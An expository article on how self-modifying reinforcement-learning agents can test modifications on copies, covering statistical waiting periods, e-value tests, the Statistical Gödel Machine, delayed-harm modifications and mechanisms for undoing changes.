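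The copy would meet at most 100 of the enormous number of possible views, one for each cell of the grid, because only the agents move and the sensors do not show them. With five actions per view, the table needs at most 500 entries. In a trial of 1,000 steps, the copy could try each entry only twice on average, compared with 40 times in a full run of 20,000 steps.

The wide view could have been worth learning. With the standard sensors, all cells whose four neighbours are empty look the same, so the agent cannot learn to turn left in one and right in another. Miles also reports that the results of the whisky experiments hardly change if the agents can see the whole grid from the start, so an agent could probably learn a table for more detailed views in a full run. Refusing the camera may therefore have been a false rejection. Settling this would take a longer trial, which Miles does not report.

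### The file-organising experiment

Miles's other test of the algorithm resembles a program running on a real computer. The environment is a row of text files, and the agent moves a pointer left or right along the row. It earns reward by sorting the lines of the file under the pointer. Meanwhile, a simulated user adds, changes and deletes files.

The reward for sorting a file is the number of lines corrected minus one tenth of the number of swaps. The agent starts with bubble sort, which repeatedly swaps neighbouring lines. Quicksort usually needs fewer swaps and so earns a higher reward. Either method takes the agent one time step.

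The difference can be large. A file of n different lines in random order has on average n − 1 lines out of place, and bubble sort needs n(n − 1)/4 swaps to sort it. The average reward is therefore

(n − 1) − n(n − 1)/40 = (n − 1)(1 − n/40).

With 20 lines, this is 9.5. If quicksort needed 30 swaps to sort the same file, it would earn 19 − 3 = 16. With 40 lines, bubble sort earns nothing on average, and with more lines it loses reward. Bubble sort is therefore worthwhile only if the files are short or already nearly in order.

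Of the three programs that modify the agent, one adds quicksort, one removes both sorting methods and one erases the Q-table.

Miles compared three agents over 500,000 steps:

| Agent | Can it run files? | What it learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning without execution | No | Moved left and right at random and used bubble sort, with fairly good results |
| Q-learning with execution | Yes, directly | Ran the program that removes the sorting methods and earned nothing from then on |
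| just-copy-it | Yes, after a trial on a copy | Swept from side to side sorting files, ran the program that adds quicksort and avoided the two harmful ones |

The Q-learning agent with execution could learn what a program did only by running it. Once the agent had lost its sorting methods, it could not use what it had learned.

The runs were much longer than on the grid because rewards vary more in this environment. Miles estimates that the agents' behaviour took about 400,000 steps to stabilise, compared with about 20,000 on the grid. He plots average reward per step in blocks of 25,000 steps, but does not state in the text how much better just-copy-it did than the agent that never ran a file.

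### How fair the comparison is

On the whisky grid, the copying agent had five actions and five sensors that the ordinary agent lacked. Four of the actions created a copy, each in a different direction, and the fifth deleted it. The extra sensors were the four modification sensors and one that read the copy's reward.

Miles argues that this did not give the copying agent an unfair advantage. Miles predicts that an ordinary Q-learning agent with the same actions and sensors would create and delete copies at random and still walk onto the whisky. Miles reports no such run, but the prediction is plausible. Q-learning does not include a step for comparing a copy's reward with the agent's own, and the agent cannot learn what a modification warning means without first ignoring one.

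The reply leaves out a simpler agent that has the modification sensors and refuses every action they flag. It would never drink the whisky, touch the soap or have to stand still. With the figures from the trial above, it would earn about 20,000 × 0.08 = 1,600 in a run. The copying agent would earn about 1,520 because it spent time on the trial. If the grid contained the legs instead of the whisky, the refusing agent would still earn about 1,600, while the copying agent would earn about 2,590.

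If every modification on the grid is harmful, much of the copying agent's advantage over ordinary Q-learning could come from its sensors. Testing modifications on a copy is worthwhile only where some of them help. The file-organising experiment is a better test in this respect because it includes an agent that never modifies itself. Miles also considers it the fairer experiment, since files modify an agent only when it chooses to run them.

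The text also omits the exact number of runs. Miles ran each agent "several times" in each environment and plotted every run. A reader can't tell from the text whether one false acceptance would mean an error rate of 20% (one in 5 runs) or 5% (one in 20).

It is also unclear whether the copy starts with the original's Q-table or an empty one, which affects what a trial measures. Miles describes it as a copy of the agent, but the rules of the whisky grid specify only the agent's sensors and actions and that it uses plain Q-learning.

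Suppose an agent earns 0.04 per step during its first 500 steps, while it is learning, and 0.08 after that. After 1,000 steps, its recorded average is 0.06. If a copy inherits the agent's table, a modification that reduces the copy's performance from 0.08 to 0.07 will still leave it above that average, so the agent will adopt the modification.

An empty table causes the opposite error in later trials. The original's new record is 0.08, while the copy has to learn from the beginning. If a modification improves performance by a quarter at every stage, the copy earns 0.05 for 500 steps and 0.10 for the next 500. Its average of 0.075 is below 0.08, so the original refuses a useful change. To avoid both errors, the agent could run a second copy that starts in the same condition but without the modification, and compare the two copies.

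The refusal of the soap does not show which kind of copy Miles used, because either kind would probably earn less than the original. A copy that inherited the table would lose it at once and have to relearn everything. A copy with an empty table would lose nothing at first, but without modification sensors it could step on the soap repeatedly.

Reading the program's code would settle these questions, but the thesis doesn't link to it. Miles wrote the environments in Python under the name MDPEA-gym and intended them as a test set for other learning algorithms. No public release or independent replication is known. The 2026 tests by Çağatan and Zhao and Gallego used the environment of Leike and colleagues, not Miles's version with its permanent effects.

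## How reward variance determines the waiting period

The lucky whisky trial and the refused camera suggest that a waiting period of 1,000 steps can be too short, but the original earns nothing while it waits. How long it should wait depends mainly on how much its reward varies and on the size of the modification's effect.

### Comparing two noisy averages

Let μ_o be the reward per step that the original would earn in the long run and μ_c the same for the copy. Let σ_o² and σ_c² be the variances of their reward in a single step. If the steps are independent, an average over n steps has a variance of σ²/n, because lucky and unlucky steps partly cancel. When both records are n steps long, the difference between the two averages has a standard error (its typical distance from the true difference) of

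SE = √( (σ_o² + σ_c²) / n ).

For large n, the measured difference is roughly normally distributed around the true difference, d = μ_c − μ_o. The trial gives the wrong verdict when chance moves the measured difference past zero, so

P(wrong verdict) ≈ Φ( −|d| / SE ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Solving for n gives the waiting period:

n = z² (σ_o² + σ_c²) / d²,

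with z = 1.645 for an error probability of 5%, 2.33 for 1% and 3.09 for 0.1%. Doubling the variances doubles the waiting period, and halving the difference quadruples it.

On the whisky grid, where the only reward is 1 at the goal, the variance per step is about equal to the average reward if the agent reaches the goal at random times. The formula then gives these waiting periods for an error probability of 5%:

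| Original's reward per step | Copy's reward per step | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.015 | 61 |
| 0.08 | 0.14 | 165 |
| 0.08 | 0.10 | 1,218 |
| 0.08 | 0.082 | about 110,000 |

A waiting period of 1,000 steps is therefore more than enough to detect a large effect, but detecting a small one, such as the improvement from 0.08 to 0.082, would take more than five times as long as a whole run on the grid.

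No waiting period helps if a modification has no effect, because the copy beats the original about half the time however long the trial lasts. Just-copy-it adopts a modification whenever the copy does better by any amount, so it adopts many useless changes and many slightly harmful ones.

### Sparse and dense rewards

Suppose that in 1,000 steps the original reaches the goal 4 times on average, and a harmed copy reaches it once on average. If these rewards are independent and rare, the number each collects in 1,000 steps follows a Poisson distribution, so the probability of exactly k rewards is e^(−m) m^k / k!, where m is the expected number. The copy passes if it collects more rewards in its 1,000 steps than the original did in its own.

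| Rewards the original collected | Probability | Probability that the copy collects more | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 63.2% | 1.16% |
| 1 | 7.3% | 26.4% | 1.94% |
| 2 | 14.7% | 8.0% | 1.18% |
| 3 | 19.5% | 1.9% | 0.37% |
| 4 or more | 56.6% | 0.14% | 0.08% |

The products add up to 4.7%, so a modification that cuts the agent's reward by three quarters passes about one trial in 21. With 5,000 steps for each record, the expected numbers are 20 and 5, and the probability of a false acceptance falls to 0.05%.

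The normal approximation gives 9% and 0.13% for the same two cases. These figures are too high because the approximation ignores ties, which just-copy-it treats as failures. Treating ties this way makes false acceptances rarer but false rejections more common. If the modification instead raised the expected reward from 1 to 4, the original would wrongly refuse it in 12% of trials at 1,000 steps and 0.11% at 5,000.

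In about two thirds of the false acceptances, the original had collected at most one reward, so its bad luck mattered more than the copy's good luck. This suggests lengthening the original's record instead of the trial. If the record were long enough to show the original's average of 4 almost exactly, the copy would need at least 5 rewards to pass, which has a probability of only 0.37%. The original can build up this record while it works instead of standing still. However, Miles's pseudocode erases the record after every trial, and an old record can be misleading if the agent has improved since.

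Dense rewards make much shorter trials possible. Suppose the agents receive a small reward at every step, with the same averages of 0.004 and 0.001 but a standard deviation of 0.005. The variance is then a hundred times smaller than with the sparse rewards, and the formula gives a waiting period of about 15 steps instead of about 1,500.

### Rewards correlated over time

These calculations assume that each step is independent of the one before. In practice, good and bad steps often come in runs. A drunk copy can spend a hundred steps in a corner far from the goal, and a user who adds many files at once gives a sorting program a long series of rewards. Each additional step in such a run adds little information.

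*A short operator proof of Hoeffding inequalities for Markov chains* (2026) describes a simple process of this kind. At each step, the process keeps its present state with probability λ and otherwise draws a new one at random. Rewards that depend on the state then have a correlation of λ^k when they are k steps apart. Adding up these correlations multiplies the variance of a long average by

1 + 2(λ + λ² + λ³ + …) = (1 + λ) / (1 − λ),

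so n correlated steps contain only as much information as

n_eff = n (1 − λ) / (1 + λ)

independent ones. With λ = 0.9, a trial of 1,000 steps is worth about 53 independent steps, and with λ = 0.99 about 5.

The same factor appears in a more general result. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that an average of bounded, independent values is far from its expected value. *Hoeffding's lemma for Markov Chains and its applications to statistical learning* (2018) extends it to correlated values. In the form used in *Efficiently Vectorized MCMC on Modern Accelerators* (2025), correlation multiplies the exponent by (1 − λ)/(1 + λ), as if the sample were smaller by that factor. This form assumes that the process has settled into a stable pattern, which an agent that is still learning has not done.

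Correlation can also make an average more reliable. An agent that takes exactly 12 steps for each trip to the goal gets sparse but almost perfectly regular rewards, so it reaches the goal 83 times in nearly every trial of 1,000 steps.

Changes in the surroundings can affect a whole trial. If the user adds few files while the original is watching, the modified copy will look worse than it is, because the original's record comes from an earlier and busier period. A second, unmodified copy would help here too, since both copies would face the same quiet period. If their rewards each have variance σ² and a correlation of 0.8, the variance of the difference falls from 2σ² to 0.4σ², and the trial can be one fifth as long.

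### Bias from unequal learning

A larger sample reduces chance errors, but it doesn't correct a comparison between agents at different stages of learning. Suppose a new camera would eventually raise the agent's reward from 0.08 to 0.10 per step, but the copy with the camera earns nothing during the 800 steps it needs to learn to use it. In a trial of 1,000 steps, the copy averages 0.10 × 200 / 1,000 = 0.02. If the original repeated this trial a hundred times, it would become more certain that the camera lowers reward, even though the camera would raise it in the long run.

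The copy's average passes 0.08 only if the trial lasts longer than

n = L μ_c / (μ_c − μ_o) = 800 × 0.10 / 0.02 = 4,000 steps,

where L is the length of the learning period. This number also has a practical meaning. In just-copy-it, the original has to learn to use the camera itself after adopting it, which costs 800 × 0.08 = 64 in lost reward. At a gain of 0.02 per step, it recovers this loss 3,200 steps later, or 4,000 steps after the adoption. Refusing the camera is therefore right for an agent with 1,000 steps left and wrong for one with 15,000 left.

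The original could compare only the part of the trial after the copy's learning period. It usually doesn't know how long learning will take, but it can divide the trial into blocks and continue as long as the copy's reward keeps rising from block to block. If rewards are sparse, each block must be long enough to show a rise.

When a modification changes how an agent learns, the original would have to watch several copies learn to estimate how well it is likely to do itself. Watching a single copy, for however long, gives only one observation of the learning process. That copy may have learned quickly by luck, and the original, which starts again from its own Q-table, may learn more slowly.

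### The cost of waiting

Three trials of 1,000 steps already keep the original idle for 15% of a run on the grid. With a waiting period of 5,000 steps, the three trials and the records needed before them would take 30,000 steps, which is longer than the whole run.

The best waiting period therefore depends on how long the agent will have to live with the result. In the sparse example, the original gives up 4 expected rewards for every 1,000 steps it waits. If it adopts the harmful modification, it loses 0.003 per step from then on. Weighting that loss by the probability of a false acceptance gives these expected costs:

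| Waiting period | Reward lost by waiting | Expected later loss, 18,000 steps left | Expected later loss, 1 million steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | 4 | 2.6 | 142 |
| 5,000 steps | 20 | 0.03 | 1.6 |

When the agent has 18,000 steps left, the shorter trial is better despite its higher error rate, because its total loss is 6.6 instead of 20. The two trials have equal losses at about 114,000 steps left, and the longer trial is far better at a million.

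### Watching until the evidence is strong enough

The right waiting period depends on the size of the modification's effect, which the agent does not yet know, so any fixed period will often be wrong. Miles suggested that the agent instead keep watching until it is "confident enough" of the effect, and called this change straightforward. But the obvious way to do it produces many errors.

An ordinary statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, such as "the modification makes no difference". It calculates a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. Rejecting the hypothesis whenever the p-value is 0.05 or less gives an error rate of 5%, but only if the tester fixes the sample size in advance and tests once. An agent that checks after every step and stops at the first p-value below 0.05 has many chances to reject a true null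 hypothesis.

Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015) discussed this problem in *Always Valid Inference*, for tests that compare two versions of a website. They noted that the error rate can more than double within 10,000 samples and reaches 100% if the tester never stops checking. If the two versions are equally good, the accumulated difference between them after n observations is typically around √n, and an ordinary test rejects the hypothesis that they are equal when this difference exceeds a fixed multiple of √n. With enough observations, the difference will eventually exceed any such multiple by chance.

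*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) measured the effect of repeated testing in simulated surveys where the features under study made no difference to people's choices. An ordinary 5% test, repeated after every 10 respondents from the 100th to the 2,500th, found a false effect in about 35% of 1,000 simulations. A test designed for continuous checking found one in fewer than 5%.

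#### E-values

Tests of the second kind often use e-values. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) defines an e-value as a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. *E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) explains it as the winnings of a gambler who starts with $1, bets against the null hypothesis and reinvests everything in each round. If the null hypothesis is true, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so a large fortune is evidence against it.

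Suppose the original runs an unmodified copy alongside the modified one and places such a bet, staking half its capital on the modified copy earning the next reward. Its capital grows by a factor of 1.5 if it wins and halves if it loses. If the modified copy is no better, it earns the next reward with probability at most 1/2, so the expected factor is at most ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.5 = 1. The original adopts the modification once its capital reaches 20.

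The agent can check its capital after every reward without raising the error rate above 5%. Suppose it stops as soon as the capital reaches 20. No stopping rule can make an unfavourable game profitable, so its expected capital when it stops is at most 1. If the capital reaches 20 with probability p, the expected capital is at least 20p, so p is at most 1/20. More generally, the probability that the capital ever reaches 1/α is at most α, a result known as Ville's inequality.

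In the sparse example, the harmed copy earns about one reward in every five. Its probability of ever reaching a capital of 20 is less than 1 in 90,000, compared with 4.7% for the fixed trial of 1,000 steps. A useful modification with the opposite effect would win four bets in five and reach 20 after an average of about 16 rewards, or 3,200 steps. A modification with a larger effect would need fewer rewards, and eight wins in a row are enough because 1.5⁸ = 25.6.

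A slow start delays an e-value test but does not make it accept a bad change. If the copy loses its first ten bets while it learns to use a new sensor, the capital falls to 0.001. The copy then needs about 53 further rewards instead of 16, so the original must be willing to wait that long.

Each bet must be fair given everything that happened before it, which is stricter than being fair on average. If rewards come in runs, a copy that has just won may be more likely to win again even though it is no better overall. The original would then have to bet on longer, nearly independent blocks, or on separate pairs of copies.

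The original also needs a rule for giving up. Low capital does not prove that the modification is useless because, as Chugg and colleagues point out, cautious bets win little even when the null hypothesis is false. The original can place a second series of bets that the copy is worse, or set a maximum number of steps. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) sets a maximum when comparing two robot control programs. After each pair of attempts, the test either ends with one of two conclusions or continues, up to a maximum set in advance. According to *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026), a test with such a maximum can use a threshold below 1/α, so it can accept a useful change sooner.

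A test that is checked continuously needs stronger evidence at any given sample size than an ordinary test would. It usually makes up for this by stopping early. In robot comparisons in *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), such tests reached a decision well before the 1,000 trials of a fixed batch when the difference was easy to detect.

### The Statistical Gödel Machine

An agent that keeps modifying itself also needs to limit the risk of error across the whole series of changes. If it tests 20 useless changes at an error rate of 5% each, the probability that it adopts at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

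In *SGM*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) proposed a method with such a limit, the Statistical Gödel Machine. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will raise its expected utility. Such proofs are unattainable for systems whose results depend on chance, so Wu and colleagues require statistical evidence instead. They published the method in October 2025 and later revised it substantially.

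#### The certificate

One part of the system proposes a change. Another runs the current version and the changed version under matching conditions, such as the same random seeds. A "gate" then accepts or rejects the change. Let X_i be the improvement in the i-th pair of runs, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and let μ be its true average. The null hypothesis is that the change does not help (μ ≤ 0).

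The gate accepts only with a certificate, a test result that would be improbable if the null hypothesis were true. The simplest certificate uses Hoeffding's inequality and accepts if the average improvement over n pairs exceeds

2 √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

A change that does not help passes with probability at most δ. With 30 pairs and δ = 0.05, the average improvement must exceed 0.45, which is almost half the largest possible improvement.

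To pass with a probability of at least 1 − β, a useful change also needs a margin for its own bad luck. The true gain μ must exceed the threshold by 2√(ln(1/β)/(2n)), and solving for n gives

n = 2 ( √ln(1/δ) + √ln(1/β) )² / μ².

With both error rates at 5%, detecting a gain of 0.1 requires about 2,400 pairs, and detecting a gain of 0.01 requires about 240,000. These numbers are high because Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the values, not their variance. If the improvements had a standard deviation of 0.2, the normal approximation would require only about 43 pairs for a gain of 0.1. Wu and colleagues therefore also offer a certificate that uses the measured variance and another based on e-values, which is their default.

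#### The error budget

The gate has a total error budget δ for the life of the system. One way to spend it is to test the k-th change at the level

δ_k = δ / (k(k + 1)) = δ (1/k − 1/(k + 1)).

Adding up these levels cancels everything except the first term, so the sum never exceeds δ. With δ = 0.05, the first change gets a level of 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%.

The main theorem is that the probability of ever accepting a change that does not help is at most δ. The system must settle on both versions before it collects new observations, and each test must be valid whatever happened earlier. The k-th test then wrongly accepts a change with probability at most δ_k. The probability of at least one such error is at most the sum of the δ_k, which is at most δ. So as long as the goal stays the same, the probability that performance never declines from one version to the next is at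 least 1 − δ.

The e-value test in the first version did not give this guarantee because it carried the capital over from one change to the next. Suppose the threshold is 10 and a good change raises the capital to 12. If a slightly harmful change then reduces the capital by a tenth, it is still above the threshold at 10.8, so the gate accepts the harmful change too. In the revised version, each test starts with a capital of 1.

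To save effort, the system first screens each change with a few observations, then runs the full test, called confirmation, only on changes that look promising. Wu and colleagues count only confirmations against the budget. In their revision, they present this as one option among several and do not claim that it always detects more improvements.

#### What the experiments found

In one experiment in the revised version, screening alone worked badly. The program estimated 36 integrals by Simpson's rule, which divides the area under a curve into strips, and each proposal changed the number of strips. At a tolerance of 0.001, the program adopted at least one non-improving change in 76.5% of runs with screening alone. Wu and colleagues observed no such errors when the program also used confirmation, whether with the shared budget or a fixed 5% level for each test.

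A second experiment simulated 40 rounds of proposals, some useful, some useless and some harmful. Each observation was +1 or −1, and a proposal passed screening if the sum of four observations was positive. A useless change has a 31% chance of passing such a screen. Confirmation used up to 512 more observations. The table gives averages over 2,000 runs, in the settings where earlier successes did not make later ones more likely:

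| Largest gain on offer | Level for each test | Runs with a non-improving change | Useful changes adopted | Final utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Fixed 5% | 3.95% | 5.4 | 1.30 |
| 0.25 | Shared budget | 0.15% | 5.0 | 1.25 |
| 0.10 | Fixed 5% | 3.95% | 1.3 | 0.12 |
| 0.10 | Shared budget | 0.15% | 0.3 | 0.03 |

When large gains were available, the shared budget reduced utility only slightly, although it required about 20% more observations. When the largest gain was 0.10, it reduced utility by about three quarters. The shared budget was also unnecessary in this simulation, since the fixed level already kept the share of runs with an error below 5%. But the fixed level does not guarantee this, and errors would accumulate over a longer series.

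Small gains are hard to confirm because each confirmation requires more evidence than the last. The first needs a capital of 40, the tenth 2,200 and the fortieth 32,800. A change with a gain of 0.10 had a 24% chance of passing the first confirmation, a 4.6% chance of passing the tenth and a 1% chance of passing the fortieth. Wu and colleagues calculated that even the best test with 512 observations could not raise the chance at the tenth confirmation above 15%.

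Bet size also matters. The test staked a fifth of its capital each time, which is too much for a small advantage. At a gain of 0.10, the losses slightly outweigh the wins in the long run, because losing 20% and then winning 20% leaves only 96% of the capital. Smaller bets avoid this, but the capital then grows too slowly to reach the threshold within 512 observations. A mixture of bet sizes did even worse at the tenth confirmation, with a probability of 1.7%.

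The evidence from machine learning is weaker. In the first version, Wu and colleagues reported that the gate certified a gain of 5.5 percentage points in image recognition after 30 paired training runs. Accuracy can in principle change by up to 100 points in either direction, so the Hoeffding certificate at their level of 0.1 would require a gain of about 39 points. The reported certificate must therefore have used a narrower range or another test. In the revision, they no longer count two other results from the first version as certified, one in image recognition and one in a simulated moon landing.

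A short trial can mislead. In another image-recognition test, a rejected change appeared to improve accuracy by 2.9 points in screening, which used four training runs of 50 passes through the data. In confirmation, which used 12 runs of 120 passes, it reduced accuracy by 4 points. The first result may have been luck. Alternatively, the change may have helped early in training and harmed later, in which case more runs of 50 passes would not have revealed the problem.

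Wu and colleagues also proved a limit on their method. In the simulated setting, each test has a maximum number of observations, and the error levels add up to a finite budget. Under these conditions, the system will accept only finitely many changes, even if useful ones never run out. An agent that must keep adapting would need longer tests as its budget shrinks, or a less strict definition of error. Later systems, such as the one in Sengupta's *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026), also use gates with a fixed error budget.

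## Harm that a trial on a copy does not reveal

Better statistics reduce errors due to chance during a trial, but a modification can also do harm after the trial ends. Miles gives the example of a bomb that takes a million steps to explode. If the modification helps the agent until then, the copy passes a trial of 1,000 steps, and the original adopts the modification.

### Why no fixed waiting period is long enough

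Suppose the original earns 0.08 per step, the trial lasts n steps, and the copy earns 0.14 per step throughout. The agent could be in either of two environments:

| Environment | Modified agent's reward up to step n | Modified agent's reward after step n |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.14 per step | 0.14 per step |
| Delayed harm | 0.14 per step | 0 |

The agent observes the same things in both environments until it has to decide, so it makes the same decision in both. It eventually loses 0.08 per step if it adopts the modification in the environment with delayed harm, and 0.06 per step if it refuses in the harmless one. If it decides at random, adopting with probability 3/7 minimizes its worst-case average loss, which is then about 0.034 per step in either environment. A longer trial doesn't help, because there is a similar pair of environments for every trial length n.

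*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) makes this argument about "traps", mistakes from which an agent cannot recover. Regret is the reward an agent loses compared with one that knew the best policy from the start. If the agent does not know in advance which action leads to the trap, every algorithm's regret grows in proportion to time in at least one of two environments. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, similarly concludes that a learner could completely test only one behaviour, because the test would take its whole life.

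Much of reinforcement learning, including the convergence proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa, avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can recover from every mistake. The results in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) suggest that safe exploration is a fundamental problem that will not disappear simply because AI advances.

A successful trial is therefore evidence of safety only if one also assumes something about how soon harm appears. Suppose a harmful modification is equally likely to fail at every step, after an average delay of D steps. A trial of n steps then detects the failure with probability

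1 − e^(−n/D).

A trial of n = 1,000 steps has a 96% chance of detecting a failure with an average delay of 300 steps, but only a 0.1% chance if the average delay is a million steps. A 95% chance of detecting the slower failure would take a trial of about 3 million steps. If a timer triggers the failure after exactly a million steps, even a trial of 999,999 steps won't detect it.

Discounting makes late harm count for less. Miles's environments use a discount factor of γ = 0.99. If the maximum reward is 1 per step, all reward more than 1,000 steps from now is worth at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ / (1 − 0.99), or about 0.004, out of a possible 100. By this standard, the agent is right to adopt the bomb, though a person who still wants sorted files a million steps later would disagree. Miles remarks in a footnote that a discounting agent would accept the destruction of the universe, if it were far enough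 in the future, in exchange for one snack now.

An agent can also ask for help from someone who knows more. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* proves an upper limit on regret for such an agent if its environment is one of a finite set, each with finitely many states. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent mostly follows an ordinary learning algorithm and asks a mentor when a situation is unfamiliar. Under the paper's assumptions, both its average loss and the share of steps on which it asks shrink towards zero over time. One assumption is that what the agent learns in one situation also applies to similar ones.

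Miles objects that people cannot intervene when an agent must act within milliseconds, as in stock trading. The objection is weaker for modifications, because a just-copy-it agent already stands still for 1,000 steps before adopting one. The larger problem is that the mentor has to know about the bomb.

An agent without a mentor could examine the modification directly. Miles finds it hard to imagine an agent that avoids the bomb without a detailed map of both its own brain and the modification. With such a map, the agent might find the timer in the code. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine similarly replaces long tests with proofs of their results where it can. However, Rice's theorem implies that no procedure can predict the behaviour of every program.

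### The sleeping copy

Miles suggests that an agent could make a "sleeping copy" of itself before every modification. If its reward later dropped far enough, the agent would wake the copy, which would not contain the bomb.

Miles also gives the main objection, which is that a modification could disable the arrangement. For example, it could make the agent's brain always return "wait". The agent would then earn nothing and never wake the copy.

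One could reverse the signal, so that the copy wakes unless the agent regularly tells it not to. An agent that only waits would send no signal, so the copy would wake. But the bomb might damage everything except the part that sends the signal. It would be safer for a separate program to read the agent's reward and wake the copy when the reward falls. Both that program and the copy would have to be where the modification could not affect them, ideally on another machine.

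The copy also becomes outdated. If it starts running after a million steps, it lacks everything the agent has learned since the modification. Any newer copies the agent made would contain the bomb too.

If the original did not delete the trial copy, the copy could provide a warning. The copy underwent the modification about 1,000 steps before the original did, so a timer that starts with the modification would go off in the copy first. The original would then have about 1,000 steps to undo the modification in itself. This would not work for a bomb set to explode on a particular date, and it requires a reliable way to undo modifications.

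### Keeping every modification under review

Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997), in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, built an agent that can undo its modifications at any later time. It makes each modification without a trial and keeps reviewing it for the rest of its life. Their success-story algorithm has three steps:

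1. Before the agent changes part of its policy, it saves the old values on a stack, a list from which it removes the newest entry first.
2. At each evaluation, it calculates its average reward per step since the newest modification still in force. It compares this with the average since the modification before that, or since the start of its life if there is no earlier one.
3. If the average since the newest modification is higher, the agent keeps everything. Otherwise it restores the values it saved before that modification and repeats the comparison for the next one on the stack.

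Let R(t) be the total reward up to time t, and let t₁ to t_V be the times of the modifications still in force, from oldest to newest. After each evaluation, the following condition holds:

R(t) / t < [R(t) − R(t₁)] / (t − t₁) < … < [R(t) − R(t_V)] / (t − t_V)

The agent has thus earned reward faster since each surviving modification than over any longer period on the list.

Suppose an agent acquires the two-square legs at step 10,000 and a new sensor at step 20,000. The sensor helps at first, but at step 30,000 a hidden timer stops all reward.

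| Steps | Reward per step | Total at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10,000 | 0.08 | 800 |
| 10,001–20,000, with the legs | 0.14 | 2,200 |
| 20,001–30,000, with the legs and sensor | 0.16 | 3,800 |
| From 30,001 | 0 | 3,800 |

The agent evaluates its modifications just before the timer goes off and again 2,000 steps later:

| Evaluation at step | Average since the start | Average since the legs | Average since the sensor | Result |
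|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 0.127 | 0.150 | 0.160 | Keeps both |
| 32,000 | 0.119 | 0.136 | 0.133 | Undoes the sensor, keeps the legs |

Just-copy-it would have accepted the sensor after its trial and never checked it again.

The success-story algorithm reacts slowly when a modification has worked well for a long time. In the example, the average reward since the sensor change falls below the average since the leg change about 1,430 steps after the timer goes off, which is one seventh of the 10,000 steps for which the sensor worked. If the timer had run for a million steps, the agent would have gone without reward for about 143,000 steps before undoing the sensor change.

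Infrequent evaluations can cause a different error. If the next evaluation came more than 17,500 steps after the timer went off, the average since the legs would have fallen below the average since the start. The agent would then undo the legs too, although they had done no harm.

Schmidhuber and colleagues say that there is no good way to schedule evaluations in advance, because the agent doesn't know how long rewards will take to arrive. In *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* (1997), Schmidhuber concludes that a learner needs actions that postpone evaluation and must learn when to use them. But these actions can protect a bad modification. In one of the 1997 programs, an instruction postpones evaluation until the agent has received a set number of further nonzero rewards. If a modification stopped all reward, the evaluation would never happen.

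As a partial safeguard, that program never lets the probability of any instruction fall below 0.001, so the agent always has some chance of trying something else and finding a reward.

Schmidhuber and colleagues tested the algorithm in a maze of 23 by 23 cells with up to seven goals, each farther from the start than the last. The learner searched for programs that led to the goals, and after each success it raised the probabilities of the instructions it had used. Some of these changes did harm only later. After the learner found goal 5, its probabilities suited that goal too closely, which made goal 6 harder to find. When the search went on too long without enough new reward, the algorithm undid some of the changes, and the learner found goal 6 sooner.

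When the learner kept its knowledge as new goals were added, it needed 873,000 steps for the whole series with the algorithm and 1.82 million without it, using the best learning rate for each. At the end, 63 changes remained in force with the algorithm and 996 without it.

The algorithm doesn't distinguish a modification that caused an improvement from one that merely came before it. If a user adds more files every month, the file-sorting program receives more reward over time, and a useless modification survives. If reward keeps falling whatever the agent does, the algorithm undoes useful modifications too. Schmidhuber and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm makes little sense in such an environment. They also don't treat survival as proof that a modification is good, writing that "No bias shift [change to the policy] is safe forever".

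### What an agent needs to undo a modification

In the 1997 programs, the agent changes its policy only through its own instructions, so it can always save the old values first. Soap and whisky change the agent from outside, so it would need a modification sensor to detect when to save the old values.

The saved values and the program that restores them must also survive. If the stack of saved values is in the same memory as the Q-table, the soap can erase both. If a modification makes the brain always wait, the stack remains intact but the agent never runs another evaluation. The stack contains only the policy, so restoring the policy does not repair a jammed gripper.

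Even an undamaged agent must have saved the right information. Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *EvoUndo*, had a language model write changes to the software around an agent, such as its settings, tools and files, together with instructions for undoing them. They then checked whether the instructions restored the earlier state under varied starting conditions. The 600 tasks had these results:

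| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The change helped, and the undo instructions passed the check | 281 |
| The change helped, but the undo instructions failed the check | 197 |
| The change did not achieve its purpose | 122 |

A trial that measured only improvement would have accepted all 478 useful changes, although the undo instructions failed for 41% of them.

In one of Sah and colleagues' examples, a change raises a time limit from 30 seconds to 60. The system then contains only the new value, so the agent can restore the old limit only if it recorded it beforehand. If there was no time limit before, the agent must instead know to delete the new one.

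Many of the failures came from a lack of suitable commands. With the original commands, which covered settings, prompts, tools and routing, even a search program with privileged information could undo only 48 of the 197 changes. When Sah and colleagues added commands for files, network connections and the order of processing steps, it could undo 191.

### Harm beyond the copy

A trial on a copy does not protect the original from what Miles calls a "bath bomb", soap that erases every agent's memory. Miles finds it hard to imagine an algorithm that could avoid this, and notes that any other agents may step on the soap anyway.

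How much the original loses depends on which parts of its memory the soap erases. If it erases only the Q-table, the original still has its reward totals, so it can finish the trial, reject the soap and learn a new table. If the soap also erases the totals and the list of tested modifications, the original has no record that a trial is in progress. It starts learning again from nothing and leaves the copy on the grid, where the copy may step on the soap again. Running the copy on a separate machine would prevent this, unless the modification can spread between machines.

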